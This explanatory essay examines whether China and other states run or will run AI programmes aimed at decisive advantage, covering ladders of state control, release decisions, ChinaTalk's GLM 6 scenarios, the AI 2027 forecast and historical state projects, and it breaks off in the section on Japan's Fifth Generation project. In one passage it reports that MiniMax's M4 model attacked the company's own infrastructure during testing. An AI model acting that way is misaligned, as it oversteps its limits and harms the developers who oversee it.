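# State-run AI programmes and the aim of decisive advantage: China and its rivals

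## Degrees of state control over AI development

Government involvement in artificial intelligence (AI) development ranges from funding research to owning laboratories. A state-run AI programme is one whose goals, budget and release decisions are set by a government, regardless of who employs the researchers. Many writers expect countries with close ties between state and economy, above all China, to run such programmes and to seek a lasting lead over their rivals. In its extreme form, that lead would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, large enough to achieve complete world domination. The extent to which such programmes already exist depends a good deal on the definition of state control, and participants in the debate define it very differently.

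### The technology and its cost

A model is a computer program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and can use them to write text, produce software or carry out tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. A model can lose that status within months, which makes the term difficult for lawmakers to use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no threshold of size or computing power. Some governments have preferred a numerical threshold because they need a rule they can enforce. A 2023 US executive order, for example, imposed reporting duties on developers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ calculations (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) compares the competing definitions and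 finds no agreement.

Training an AI model produces weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. A developer can also release a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers send in requests, in which case it can still cut a customer off.

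Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, shows that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has improved by only about 49 percent a year, and the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold annually. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a unit of measure.

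Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Some writers use a stricter definition, such as Hastings-Woodhouse, who uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The Chinese term in official plans, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which is AI that can perform a variety of tasks and is already on sale. Only the context can show whether a Chinese plan that promotes it refers to machines equal to people or to better versions of existing chatbots.

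Superintelligence usually means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, but an American official who speaks of a national effort in super intelligence may mean only ordinary AI. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). In December some agencies were still writing "AI", while the White House was using the new name for, among other things, a children's competition (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

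Governments become involved in AI development because it costs so much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and staying at the frontier costs a company far more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic, a leading US developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its rival OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A one-gigawatt data centre, which draws enough power for about a million US homes, costs $38 billion up front. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so their sales cover much less of these costs.

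Even a well-funded company needs things that only governments can grant, such as building permits and licences to trade in advanced chips. It may also need its government's help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights, according to a finding by RAND, a US research institute, that Hastings-Woodhouse cites.

### Close ties between state and economy

Where state and economy are close, a government can influence companies by several means besides the law. It owns firms, as well as banks that lend to other firms. In China, state-owned enterprises accounted for over 60 percent of stock-market value in 2019 and, by various estimates, 23 to 28 percent of national output in 2017. Industrial plans list the sectors officials should promote. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes provinces and cities competing to invest in the sectors favoured by the plan for 2026–30, including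 AI. The Chinese Communist Party has committees inside companies, including private ones, and state investors hold shares in private firms, sometimes very small stakes that carry special rights.

Scholars have three terms for such arrangements, which people often use interchangeably. State capitalism is the broadest term and means that the state itself does business in a market economy, chiefly through companies it owns or controls. The developmental state is a model that scholars drew from post-war Japan, in which a capable bureaucracy picks industries and guides mostly private firms towards them with cheap credit and protection to promote growth. In party-state capitalism, the ruling party's security comes before growth. Officials treat economic questions as matters of national security, discipline business owners, and blur the line between public and private firms. Taiwanese economists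 coined this last term to describe Taiwan under the Kuomintang, but it now mostly refers to China.

The difference affects what a government is likely to give up when developing AI. Officials in a developmental state want successful companies and will tolerate some independence to get them, while a party worried about its own security might accept a slower company if it is obedient.

### A ladder of state control

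These terms describe whole economies, but a single country can have AI projects under very different degrees of state control. The scale below therefore classifies individual projects.

| Rung | Who sets the goal? | Who pays? | Who holds the model? | Who may release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Funding | Researchers, within the terms of a grant | The state, wholly or partly | The university or firm | The university or firm |
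| 2. Steering | The firm, within state priorities | Mostly the firm, with state loans, subsidies or chips | The firm | The firm |
| 3. Inspection | The firm | The firm | The firm, with officials able to test it | The firm, once officials have seen it |
| 4. Control of access | The firm or the state | The firm, or the state as customer | Usually the firm, perhaps on secure premises | The state |
| 5. Ownership or command | The state | The state | The state | The state, unless it leaves the choice to the laboratory |

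Steering means directing privately owned firms through money, permits, chips, party channels and informal instructions. Yu sums up the Chinese approach with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The state plans the power supply, the computing hubs and the training of engineers, and companies compete using these resources. Companies still choose their products, but those that officials dislike become harder to pursue.

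The 2023 US executive order was a form of inspection. Developers of the largest models had to notify the government of their training plans and disclose the results of tests for dangerous behaviour, though, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, they never had to run any particular test. Officials could learn about the models but had no power to stop them. Control of access adds that power by letting the government keep a model from the public, from foreigners or from everyone outside a short list, as the US government did for a time in June 2026 with Anthropic's Fable 5.

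The highest degree of state control is ownership or full command. Nationalisation brings a private company under that control, but writers now use the term inconsistently. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses "soft" nationalisation to mean equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and the free-market think tank rejects both the soft and hard kinds. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* applies the same phrase to reporting rules, classified work and early government access, none of which involves owning shares. People who agree that soft nationalisation is under way in the United States may therefore be referring to quite different events.

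The June 2026 Cairo Review essay also describes a likely American progression from visibility to conditional permission to "operational integration", with seizure as a last resort. Under operational integration, a company would do classified development in secure facilities with priority access to chips and power, and the government would direct part of the company's capacity. Shareholders would keep their shares. A programme should count as state-run once the government controls access to the model and sets the goals and budget, whether or not it has bought the company.

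Controlling access to AI is not enough to make its development state-run. A medicines regulator decides which drugs may go on sale, but nobody calls the pharmaceutical industry state-run, because the regulator cannot tell a company which disease to work on and does not take the drug for its own exclusive use.

### Three hard cases

A private laboratory might train all its models on state-owned chips. If the state rents out those chips as a utility sells electricity, and the laboratory could go elsewhere, this is funding or mild steering. If there is no other supplier, the state can end the laboratory's work by declining to renew a lease, so the laboratory has a strong reason to heed officials' wishes. Some proposals rely on this dependence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a US-led public-private project that would absorb private developers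 by allocating the best chips, without banning them from working alone. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a harsher route under the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president direct scarce supplies to national defence. By monopolising compute, the government might in effect ban frontier training outside its own project, though lawyers dispute whether the act allows this.

A state that leases chips to a laboratory has power over it, which the state may or may not use. The laboratory becomes part of a state-run programme when the lease sets conditions on what it trains and who receives the resulting model. If the finished weights are stored in a government data centre, officials can also keep them, even if the state owns nothing but the building.

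Some state laboratories may publish everything they build. Switzerland's federal institutes of technology are a close example. They built a language model called Apertus on a public supercomputer and published it in 2025. Judged by ownership, such a laboratory is under the highest degree of state control. But if its scientists publish out of professional custom and no minister has a say, the government is doing little more than funding research. If a minister chose the goal and ordered publication, the programme is fully state-run, and may serve a purpose such as weakening a rival's sales or spreading national standards. In both cases the state gives up exclusive use of the model, since a foreign army can download it on the same day as everyone else.

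The reverse case is a private firm whose best model only the security services may use. Its classification depends on who imposed the restriction. In 2026 Anthropic itself withheld its Mythos model from the public and gave it to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, as The Cairo Review recounts. From outside, that looks much like a government restriction, but the company could have decided otherwise. If the state instead commissions the model, pays for it and forbids its sale, the model comes from a state-run programme, even if the firm has private shareholders and sells a weaker chatbot to the public. The firm as a whole is still not state-run. Because one company can house both kinds of work, the ladder applies to programmes rather than companies.

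### Ownership and release

Ownership is a poor guide to state control in all three cases, and this was true of China long before the present models. Milhaupt and Zheng (2015), in *Beyond Ownership*, argue that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned firms, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. The state collected little or nothing in dividends from the firms it owned and often failed to get its major decisions carried out there. Large private firms, meanwhile, received subsidies, cultivated officials and carried out party policy. The article predates the AI boom and much of the party's later tightening over business, so it is not evidence of how much control the state has over any AI company now. Its argument about shareholdings does not depend on the date, and it also applies outside China. The US government forced out the chief executive of General Motors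 in March 2009 by threatening to withhold bailout money, before it acquired its 60 percent stake in June.

Milhaupt and Zheng argue that influence between Chinese firms and the state runs both ways, and that much of what looks like state direction is firms capturing the state and winning favours from it. Subsidies and friendly officials are therefore weak evidence of state control. Better evidence would come from a decision on which the company and the government want different things, such as whether to release a model. A developer usually wants customers, and an open-weight developer wants users everywhere, while a government that hopes for an advantage over other states wants to keep some capabilities at home.

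Release also determines who else has the capability. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have taken authority over the national-security uses of every technology that alters state power, whether it began in public or private hands, without needing to own the underlying science. This is a broad claim, and the paper's comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because model weights can spread around the world within hours. The period before release therefore matters more for AI, because a government that acts a day late can no longer keep the model exclusive, even if it owns the laboratory.

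A government's power to veto a model's release is an imperfect test of its control. A company can use a model internally without releasing it, for instance to speed up its own research, and the government may have no say over that important use. Authority is also harder to observe than ownership, because share registers are often public but an official's phone call leaves no public record, and a company that expects a refusal may never ask for permission. The best evidence comes from public disagreements between developers and officials over whether to release a model, where outsiders could see who gave way.

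## Why a state-run AI programme is expected in China

The case for expecting China to run its own programme for advanced AI is mostly an inference from what AI is worth to a state and from how the Chinese state has behaved in the past. It has five premises:

1. Advanced AI matters to national power as few technologies do.
2. A government that recognises this will want command of it.
3. The Chinese party-state, the joined structure of the Communist Party and the government, has the legal and economic means to take command.
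4. It has taken command of strategic technology before.
5. Private firms would not reach the most advanced AI alone, or the party would not trust them with it.

If all five hold, a state-run programme is to be expected. But much of the evidence is about "command" in the sense of controlling access, such as keeping a model from foreigners, while the conclusion is about "command" in the sense of setting a programme's goals and budget.

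### AI and national power

Hacking is the clearest case of an AI model already giving one state something its rivals lack. The Cairo Review describes reports from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use the model against Chinese interests, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security firm 360, has said China needs its own Mythos. His company sells to the government and might well profit from one.

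For most other uses, AI's power comes from wide adoption. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects comparisons between his chips and atomic bombs because the same chips serve video games, logistics and medical imaging. Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips, but his view is consistent with China's "AI Plus" programme, which aims to put AI into industry, services and public administration. A secret model in one laboratory would do little to achieve that aim.

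In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) doubt that China can turn AI into economic leadership, because of its economic governance and a cycle of weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices. If they are right, even an excellent model built by a government programme would not remove the main obstacle. AI's importance to national power is therefore a reason for a state-run programme mainly when a capability is worth more if nobody else has it.

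### What governments have wanted

Until recently, governments showed little sign of wanting to run AGI research. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, twice tried to list every active AGI project. The first attempt, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), found 45 projects in 30 countries. Few had military links, and most of those were American academic groups with military funding. All six projects in China were small, though some belonged to organisations that could have expanded them quickly.

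For *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched more widely and found 72 active projects, five of them based in China. Only three were wholly or partly governmental. The two wholly governmental projects, the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, both belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Nine of the 72 had military links. Using the same method, the researchers counted four governmental projects and ten with military links among those active in 2017, so state involvement had not grown.

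The military links mostly involved basic research. Both Chinese government projects, for example, had worked with the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. However, they relied on published information, searched mainly in English and could not establish whether 61 of the 72 projects had a military link. They excluded secret programmes and deep-learning projects that did not explicitly aim at AGI, although deep learning is the method behind today's frontier models. The surveys are good evidence that no large public programme existed in 2020, but weak evidence about whether hidden ones did.

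By the summer of 2026 Chinese officials wanted more control over AI. The commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, three leading developers, to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times reports that officials discussed making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. They had not decided whether to impose the limits or how broad they would be. In *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported warnings from policy analysts that regulation might soon change because Chinese open-weight models were nearing the frontier.

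President Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai on 17 July that promoted Chinese open-source models and promised to help other countries develop AI. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) describes both this offer and Beijing's tightening control over its most advanced technology. The two policies are compatible if the state shares ordinary models and withholds a few exceptional ones. Both concern who may use a model once a company has built it, and neither would have the government decide what to build. They are therefore evidence that Beijing wants to control access to AI, but little evidence that it wants to run the research.

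### Means and precedents

The premise that the party-state could take command of AI development is the hardest to dispute. It registers models, allocates computing power, reviews companies' security and buys much of what they sell. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the US company Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China.

China's past state-run projects are only a partial guide to how it would develop AI. It developed nuclear weapons and a satellite under the secret "Two Bombs, One Satellite" programme, and under Mao Zedong it built industrial cities in the remote west to hide defence production from the United States and the Soviet Union. These projects show that the state can concentrate resources and keep a secret for decades. But China had almost no private industry in Mao's time, so the government was directing people and factories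 it already controlled. The leading AI developers are mostly private companies that compete with each other for staff and customers.

A closer precedent is the crackdown on internet companies that began in 2020, when regulators stopped the financial firm Ant Group from selling shares and later punished the ride-hailing company Didi. *China's Mythos Moment* (2026), an article by the staff of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that AI companies that remember Ant and Didi will probably comply with officials' requests, which is evidence that Beijing can take command. But Jordan, one of the contributors, thinks the crackdown also taught Xi that he cannot rely on the state to produce the breakthroughs needed to keep pace at the frontier, which gives Beijing a reason to hold back.

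### Whether private firms need the state

Chinese developers have much less money than their American rivals, which is the best reason to think they would fall short on their own. So far they have stayed close. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came near the leading US models in July 2026 at a fraction of the cost, and in June the company's co-founder, Tang Jie, had predicted a Chinese equal to Mythos before the end of the year. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, notes that Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI, but his account centres on brutal competition between domestic firms. These firms benefit from state planning, but they have stayed close without the state setting their research goals. That could change if the cost of training keeps rising faster than their sales.

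A company may be able to build a model that officials do not trust it to publish. Moonshot AI, a private developer in Beijing, faced this problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training while keeping its general programming skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions. It still did better than its predecessor, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

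A week earlier, the government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Moonshot may have been anticipating these rules, or it may have acted on its own judgement. Aqib, another ChinaTalk contributor, points out that Chinese developers talk to regulators regularly and informally, and would probably seek their approval before releasing a dangerous model. Either way, officials got a weaker public model without taking over the company. But Moonshot did this by not building the full capability into its public model, which doesn't help a government that wants the capability for itself.

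### The cost of compulsion

The main objection to expecting a state programme is that the party-state can already compel firms, so it has little need to seize them, and seizing them could ruin what the government wanted from them. The Cairo Review makes this case in most detail. It argues that officials cannot simply order a leading laboratory's essentials into existence. Such a laboratory needs elite engineers, contact with open research networks, paying customers, and enough freedom to try new model designs and change its products quickly.

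If the state took command of an AI laboratory, the best researchers might leave and the rest might spend their time satisfying superiors. New versions would come more slowly, and the laboratory could fall behind its rivals even with privileged access to state computing power. The essay calls this the "paradox of control" and finds signs that Beijing is aware of it. Chinese policy documents promise better pay for researchers, easier movement between companies and institutes, and support for private firms. A law passed in 2025 reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy.

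The essay does list five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- An indispensable laboratory resists state guidance, especially on military or security work.
- A model causes a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack or large-scale unrest.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan.
- The United States crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
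- Firms escape control over computing power by using foreign clusters or foreign capital.

Even then, the paper predicts that tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions would come before any formal expropriation. It describes the American breakthrough as perhaps the most important of the five. Mythos was a partial test of this, and Chinese officials responded by holding meetings about exports, leaks and investors.

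Nobody knows how much compulsion would slow Chinese AI research, because it has never been tried on a leading laboratory. Researchers may also be less free to leave than the objection assumes. The Straits Times has reported that China is expanding travel curbs on top AI talent at private firms, though such curbs cannot ensure that the engineers who stay will work well.

The objection is also stronger against seizing companies than against ordering projects. If officials commissioned a single secret model from one team, the damage might be limited to the researchers drawn into it.

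### The value of secrecy

A government might accept slower research if secrecy were valuable enough, and secrecy is most valuable for hacking. A software flaw that only one state knows about remains useful until the victim repairs it. If the model that found the flaw is public, the victim can use the same model to find and fix the flaw. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security because they help organisations inspect their own software. That would be a disadvantage for an intelligence service planning to break into that software.

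Jordan writes in ChinaTalk that the benefits of publishing a powerful model, such as goodwill abroad and lost sales for Western companies, are spread thinly. The harm falls on the security apparatus, which does not want to share hacking tools with its enemies and so has the stronger motive to fight over the decision. At a roundtable in May 2026, some Chinese lawyers proposed rules that would give the apparatus what it wants. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, and more advanced technology would require a security review. The state would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion.

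Secrecy is less persuasive as a reason for a state programme because its benefits don't last long. If several Chinese laboratories are only months apart in capability, hiding one laboratory's model achieves little unless the government also restrains the others. That would extend the drawbacks of compulsion to the whole industry.

In July 2026, ChinaTalk explored the choice by imagining that Z.ai had built GLM 6, a model that could hack as well as Mythos. Its staff wrote three possible futures for the model.

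In the first scenario, Z.ai immediately publishes its model's weights. Within days, security specialists discover that the model can find previously unknown flaws, but companies around the world are already adopting it. Beijing tolerates the risk for the sake of the market. Later models face stricter licensing, including checks on their hacking ability.

In the second scenario, access comes in stages, as it did when Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations. Ministries and state companies such as the electricity firm State Grid use GLM 6 first, to repair their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security looks for flaws to exploit abroad. Wider release stalls because no official wants the blame for what might follow. Provincial governments and large technology firms get access after two months, other Chinese companies some months later, and the public gets a weakened version.

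In the third, the state keeps the full-strength model for itself. Companies must report each major update and give the government exclusive access. Z.ai sells a weakened model to the public and builds cyber weapons for the state, using computing power that officials persuaded its rivals to sign over. Its researchers are vetted and must surrender their passports before doing government work. Beijing then uses the model against poorly defended countries and frightens Paraguay into dropping its recognition of Taiwan.

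Each of the four contributors gave odds:

| Contributor | Open release | Staged access | Secret state use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Only secret state use would count as a state-run programme, because in the other two futures the government at most decides who may use a model that Z.ai built for its own purposes. On average, the group thought the chance of such a programme was low but far from negligible. The four colleagues disagreed widely, however, and were judging a single imagined model.

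Aqib raised his estimate of the odds of open release after Moonshot published its powerful Kimi K3 without visible scrutiny. Lily doubted that the party would expect state involvement to improve on what private firms had already achieved. Zhang ranked secrecy first for three reasons. First, Chinese officials had begun to talk about preventing AI risks before they spread, which in her view rules out a relaxed approach to release. Second, China has a long history of secret strategic projects. Third, a model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory, since satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show which chips it contains or how heavily it uses them.

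She thinks a secret laboratory would be hard to staff. China has few star AI researchers and they know each other, so people would notice if they disappeared into one. Many have also lived abroad, so officials might not trust them there. Her scenario therefore has the government absorb part of Z.ai instead of building a laboratory from scratch. Her argument makes a hidden programme plausible but is not evidence that one exists, and she concedes that outsiders would not find out.

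Events since July look most like staged access, with companies taking the lead. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, Ma (2026) reported on 8 December that MiniMax had withheld some capabilities of its new M4 model from the public version. In MiniMax's tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes that no one had publicly reported breaking before, and had attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax said it would offer the restricted capabilities to a limited set of domestic research institutions. The Global Times, the party newspaper that published the article, presented such restrictions as the companies' own initiative. Outsiders would also see a weakened public model and a stronger restricted one if the state were secretly using the full version.

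### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a scenario that gives dates for developments in AI. It contains the best-known forecast of a Chinese state programme, in which China centralises its AI research, a much larger effort than the secret use of one model. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered their forecasts up to the end of 2026, including this one, substantially better grounded than the later ones.

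In the AI 2027 scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the best American models. Xi has long been suspicious of software companies, but hawks in the party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race, and he begins nationalising AI research. AI companies must start sharing information immediately. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent and pool their methods, data and computing power.

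The government also creates a secure development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and housing for the researchers. The collective uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and over 80 percent of new chips go to the zone. Meanwhile, Chinese intelligence prepares to steal the weights of the leading American model, and steals them in February 2027.

The scenario correctly predicted when officials would become alarmed. The commerce ministry met with AI companies in June and early July 2026, and leading Chinese models were close behind American ones, much as forecast. But the officials discussed exports, leaks and investors. There is no public evidence of a merger or of a secure zone for the country's best researchers, and Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba and others were still releasing competing models in the autumn and winter. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*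 describes a state-backed project in Wuhan by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, but that project tests a different route to AGI, through AI that interacts with its surroundings.

DeepSeek, the real company that DeepCent most resembles, remained private. On 3 December it published a risk policy under which an internal ethics committee must approve the release of weights for its riskier models. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee has at least seven members, from management and from teams such as security, law and product development, and that it may invite outside experts.

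DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best existing open-weight models after an ordinary safety assessment. A model that matches or beats them needs further analysis and the committee's approval. If a model reaches the level of the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish its weights only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety. The business outlet Yicai, which published Liu's article, had reported in November that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control after a funding round with 31 investors. Officials may still be able to overrule the committee with a phone call, but DeepSeek has not been absorbed into a state collective.

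Parts of the forecast cannot be judged yet. The merger was due to take about a year, until mid-2027. The figures for computing power are hard to check because, as ChinaTalk notes, nobody has a confident estimate of how much China has. But companies were due to start sharing information immediately, and there is no public sign that they have.

The scenario's weakest point is Xi's motive for creating the collective. When the fictional US president considers nationalising the leading American laboratory, advisers from the technology industry warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and the president holds off. Xi has no such advisers in the scenario, although nationalisation carries the same risk in China. Pooling chips would ease a shortage, but it would also end the competition that brought Chinese firms so close to the frontier. If the collective were badly run, it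 could easily set China back by more than the six months it was meant to recover.

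## What earlier state technology programmes achieved

People who expect China to run a state AI programme often point to its first nuclear weapons, and people who want an American one cite the Manhattan Project. Both produced the weapons their governments wanted. In the 1980s, Japan's government began a ten-year project closer to today's AI, to build computers that could reason, but Japanese companies had little use for the result. States have done some kinds of technical work very well and others badly, so the prospects of a state AI programme depend partly on which of these projects AI resembles.

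### Two Bombs, One Satellite

In 1999 the Chinese government coined the name "Two Bombs, One Satellite" for its early work on nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and satellites. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) dates the official start of the nuclear programme to 15 January 1955. American nuclear threats during a Taiwan Strait crisis had alarmed Mao. In April 1956 he told the party's leaders that China needed the bomb "if we don't want to be bullied" (National Security Archive).

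The Soviet Union promised in 1957 to supply China with a prototype atomic bomb. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, broke the promise in June 1959, and the Soviet Union withdrew more than 1,400 advisers and technicians. China continued alone with Project 596, named after the year and month of Khrushchev's decision.

A dedicated ministry ran China's nuclear industry. Guidelines from July 1958, quoted in *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, gave the programme priority: "Any other projects for our country's reconstruction will have to take second place." In July 1961, during a severe food crisis, the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee (1961) called for more students, scientists, health officials and labourers for nuclear work, along with factories and hospitals. It also classed all the ministry's supplies as military transport, to keep them secret and on time. Senior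 officials still disagreed in 1961 and 1962 about whether to continue the programme, until a committee whose leaders included Premier Zhou Enlai and Marshal Nie Rongzhen took charge in November 1962.

Scientists were harder to find than labourers. The CIA's *Cost of the Program*, an intelligence paper from the mid-1960s, estimated that about 3,000 Chinese had earned doctorates abroad, while only a few hundred people had done graduate work in the physical sciences at home, so the programme relied on returnees. Of the 23 scientists the government honoured for this work in 1999, 19 had studied abroad, mostly in the United States or Britain. Some specialists received western-style houses, and officials cut back the political meetings and manual labour that had disrupted research. The work was so secret that Wang Ganchang, a physicist trained in Berlin, lived under a false name for 17 years.

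China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, with a yield of 22 kilotons. Two years later it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead. On 17 June 1967, 32 months after the first test, it exploded a hydrogen bomb of 3.3 megatons, and on 24 April 1970 it put a satellite into orbit.

By then the state was attacking its own scientists. The Cultural Revolution was Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society, and during it officials and Red Guards treated a foreign education as a sign of spying. By September 1971 they had persecuted more than 4,000 staff at the nuclear centre in Qinghai. Over 40 killed themselves, and the authorities executed five. Zhou had drawn up a list of people to protect, but it covered only a few of the scientists.

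Nobody outside China knew how much its nuclear bomb had cost. In *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?*, Barnett (1966), an army engineer, used American prices to estimate that the facilities needed for such a programme cost $2.5 billion up to the first test. Other published estimates started at $250 million, and one could be read as implying $6.8 billion. Barnett calculated that $2.4 billion would have bought China 38 foreign-built fertiliser plants, enough to meet the lowest estimate of what its farms needed. But his figure for annual spending, $470 million, was only about 1 percent of national output.

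In its paper, the CIA gave more weight to the skilled people the nuclear programme used than to the money. The programme employed between 300 and 1,000 of China's best scientists and engineers. For lack of such people, Chinese industry could not make the precision machinery that two of the country's largest steel mills needed, and the mills had been crippled since the Soviet withdrawal. Many of the scientists would otherwise have been teaching, so the CIA thought it conceivable that a crash programme would, within a few years, leave China with fewer highly trained researchers than it would have had without one. It concluded that China had "sufficient technical manpower to make progress toward almost any relatively narrow objective", but that progress elsewhere would be very slow. This was a rival's assessment, but Zhou himself told visitors in November 1964 that the bomb had been an enormous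 burden on the economy.

### The Manhattan Project

When the American atomic bomb project began, physicists already had a fairly good idea of what would work. In March 1940 two physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb needed only 1 to 10 kilograms of pure uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Most of the remaining work was industrial, because separating that form from ordinary uranium, or making plutonium as a substitute, required enormous plants. The US Army Corps of Engineers ran the project from 1942 to 1946 under General Leslie Groves. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion. Over 90 percent of the money was spent on building factories and producing bomb material, and less than 10 percent on developing and making the weapons.

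The Allies hurried to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany had organised a uranium project by April 1939. Many of the scientists working for the Allies were refugees who knew how good their former colleagues were, and they assumed that Germany was ahead. But in early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and handed the research to a civilian council. Germany had largely dropped out by the time the United States greatly expanded its own project to beat it.

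The supposed race justified risks that the Americans might otherwise have avoided. Groves paid to develop several methods of producing bomb material simultaneously, since nobody knew which would work. Builders started on a huge uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, before engineers had a usable version of the porous barrier on which the process depended. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the world's first nuclear reactor beneath the stands of a football field in Chicago. The project's leaders had planned to build it in a forest outside the city, but a labour dispute held up construction there and they did not want to wait.

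In late 1943 the Allies created the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies to find out how far German nuclear research had progressed. Papers they captured in Strasbourg in November 1944 showed that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. The following spring the mission dismantled an experimental reactor at Haigerloch that had never sustained a chain reaction. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory once the German threat had gone, but nearly everyone else stayed. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

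The mistaken estimate explains the project's hurried start, but the project continued for other reasons. By late 1944 it had factories and a budget, and the bomb might end the war against Japan. A government that starts an AI programme because it overestimates a rival could likewise find the programme hard to stop when better intelligence arrives.

Intelligence services can also underestimate a secret programme. Documents at the National Security Archive show that when China tested its bomb in 1964, American analysts could not work out where China had got the uranium. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou, which they did not think could have produced enough in time.

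### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was an attempt to build artificial intelligence by government plan. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced it in 1981 and started work in April 1982. The ministry wanted a computer that could understand spoken instructions, reason as people do and explain its conclusions. The design used logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine derives what follows from them. About 1,000 processors would work on a problem at once to make this fast.

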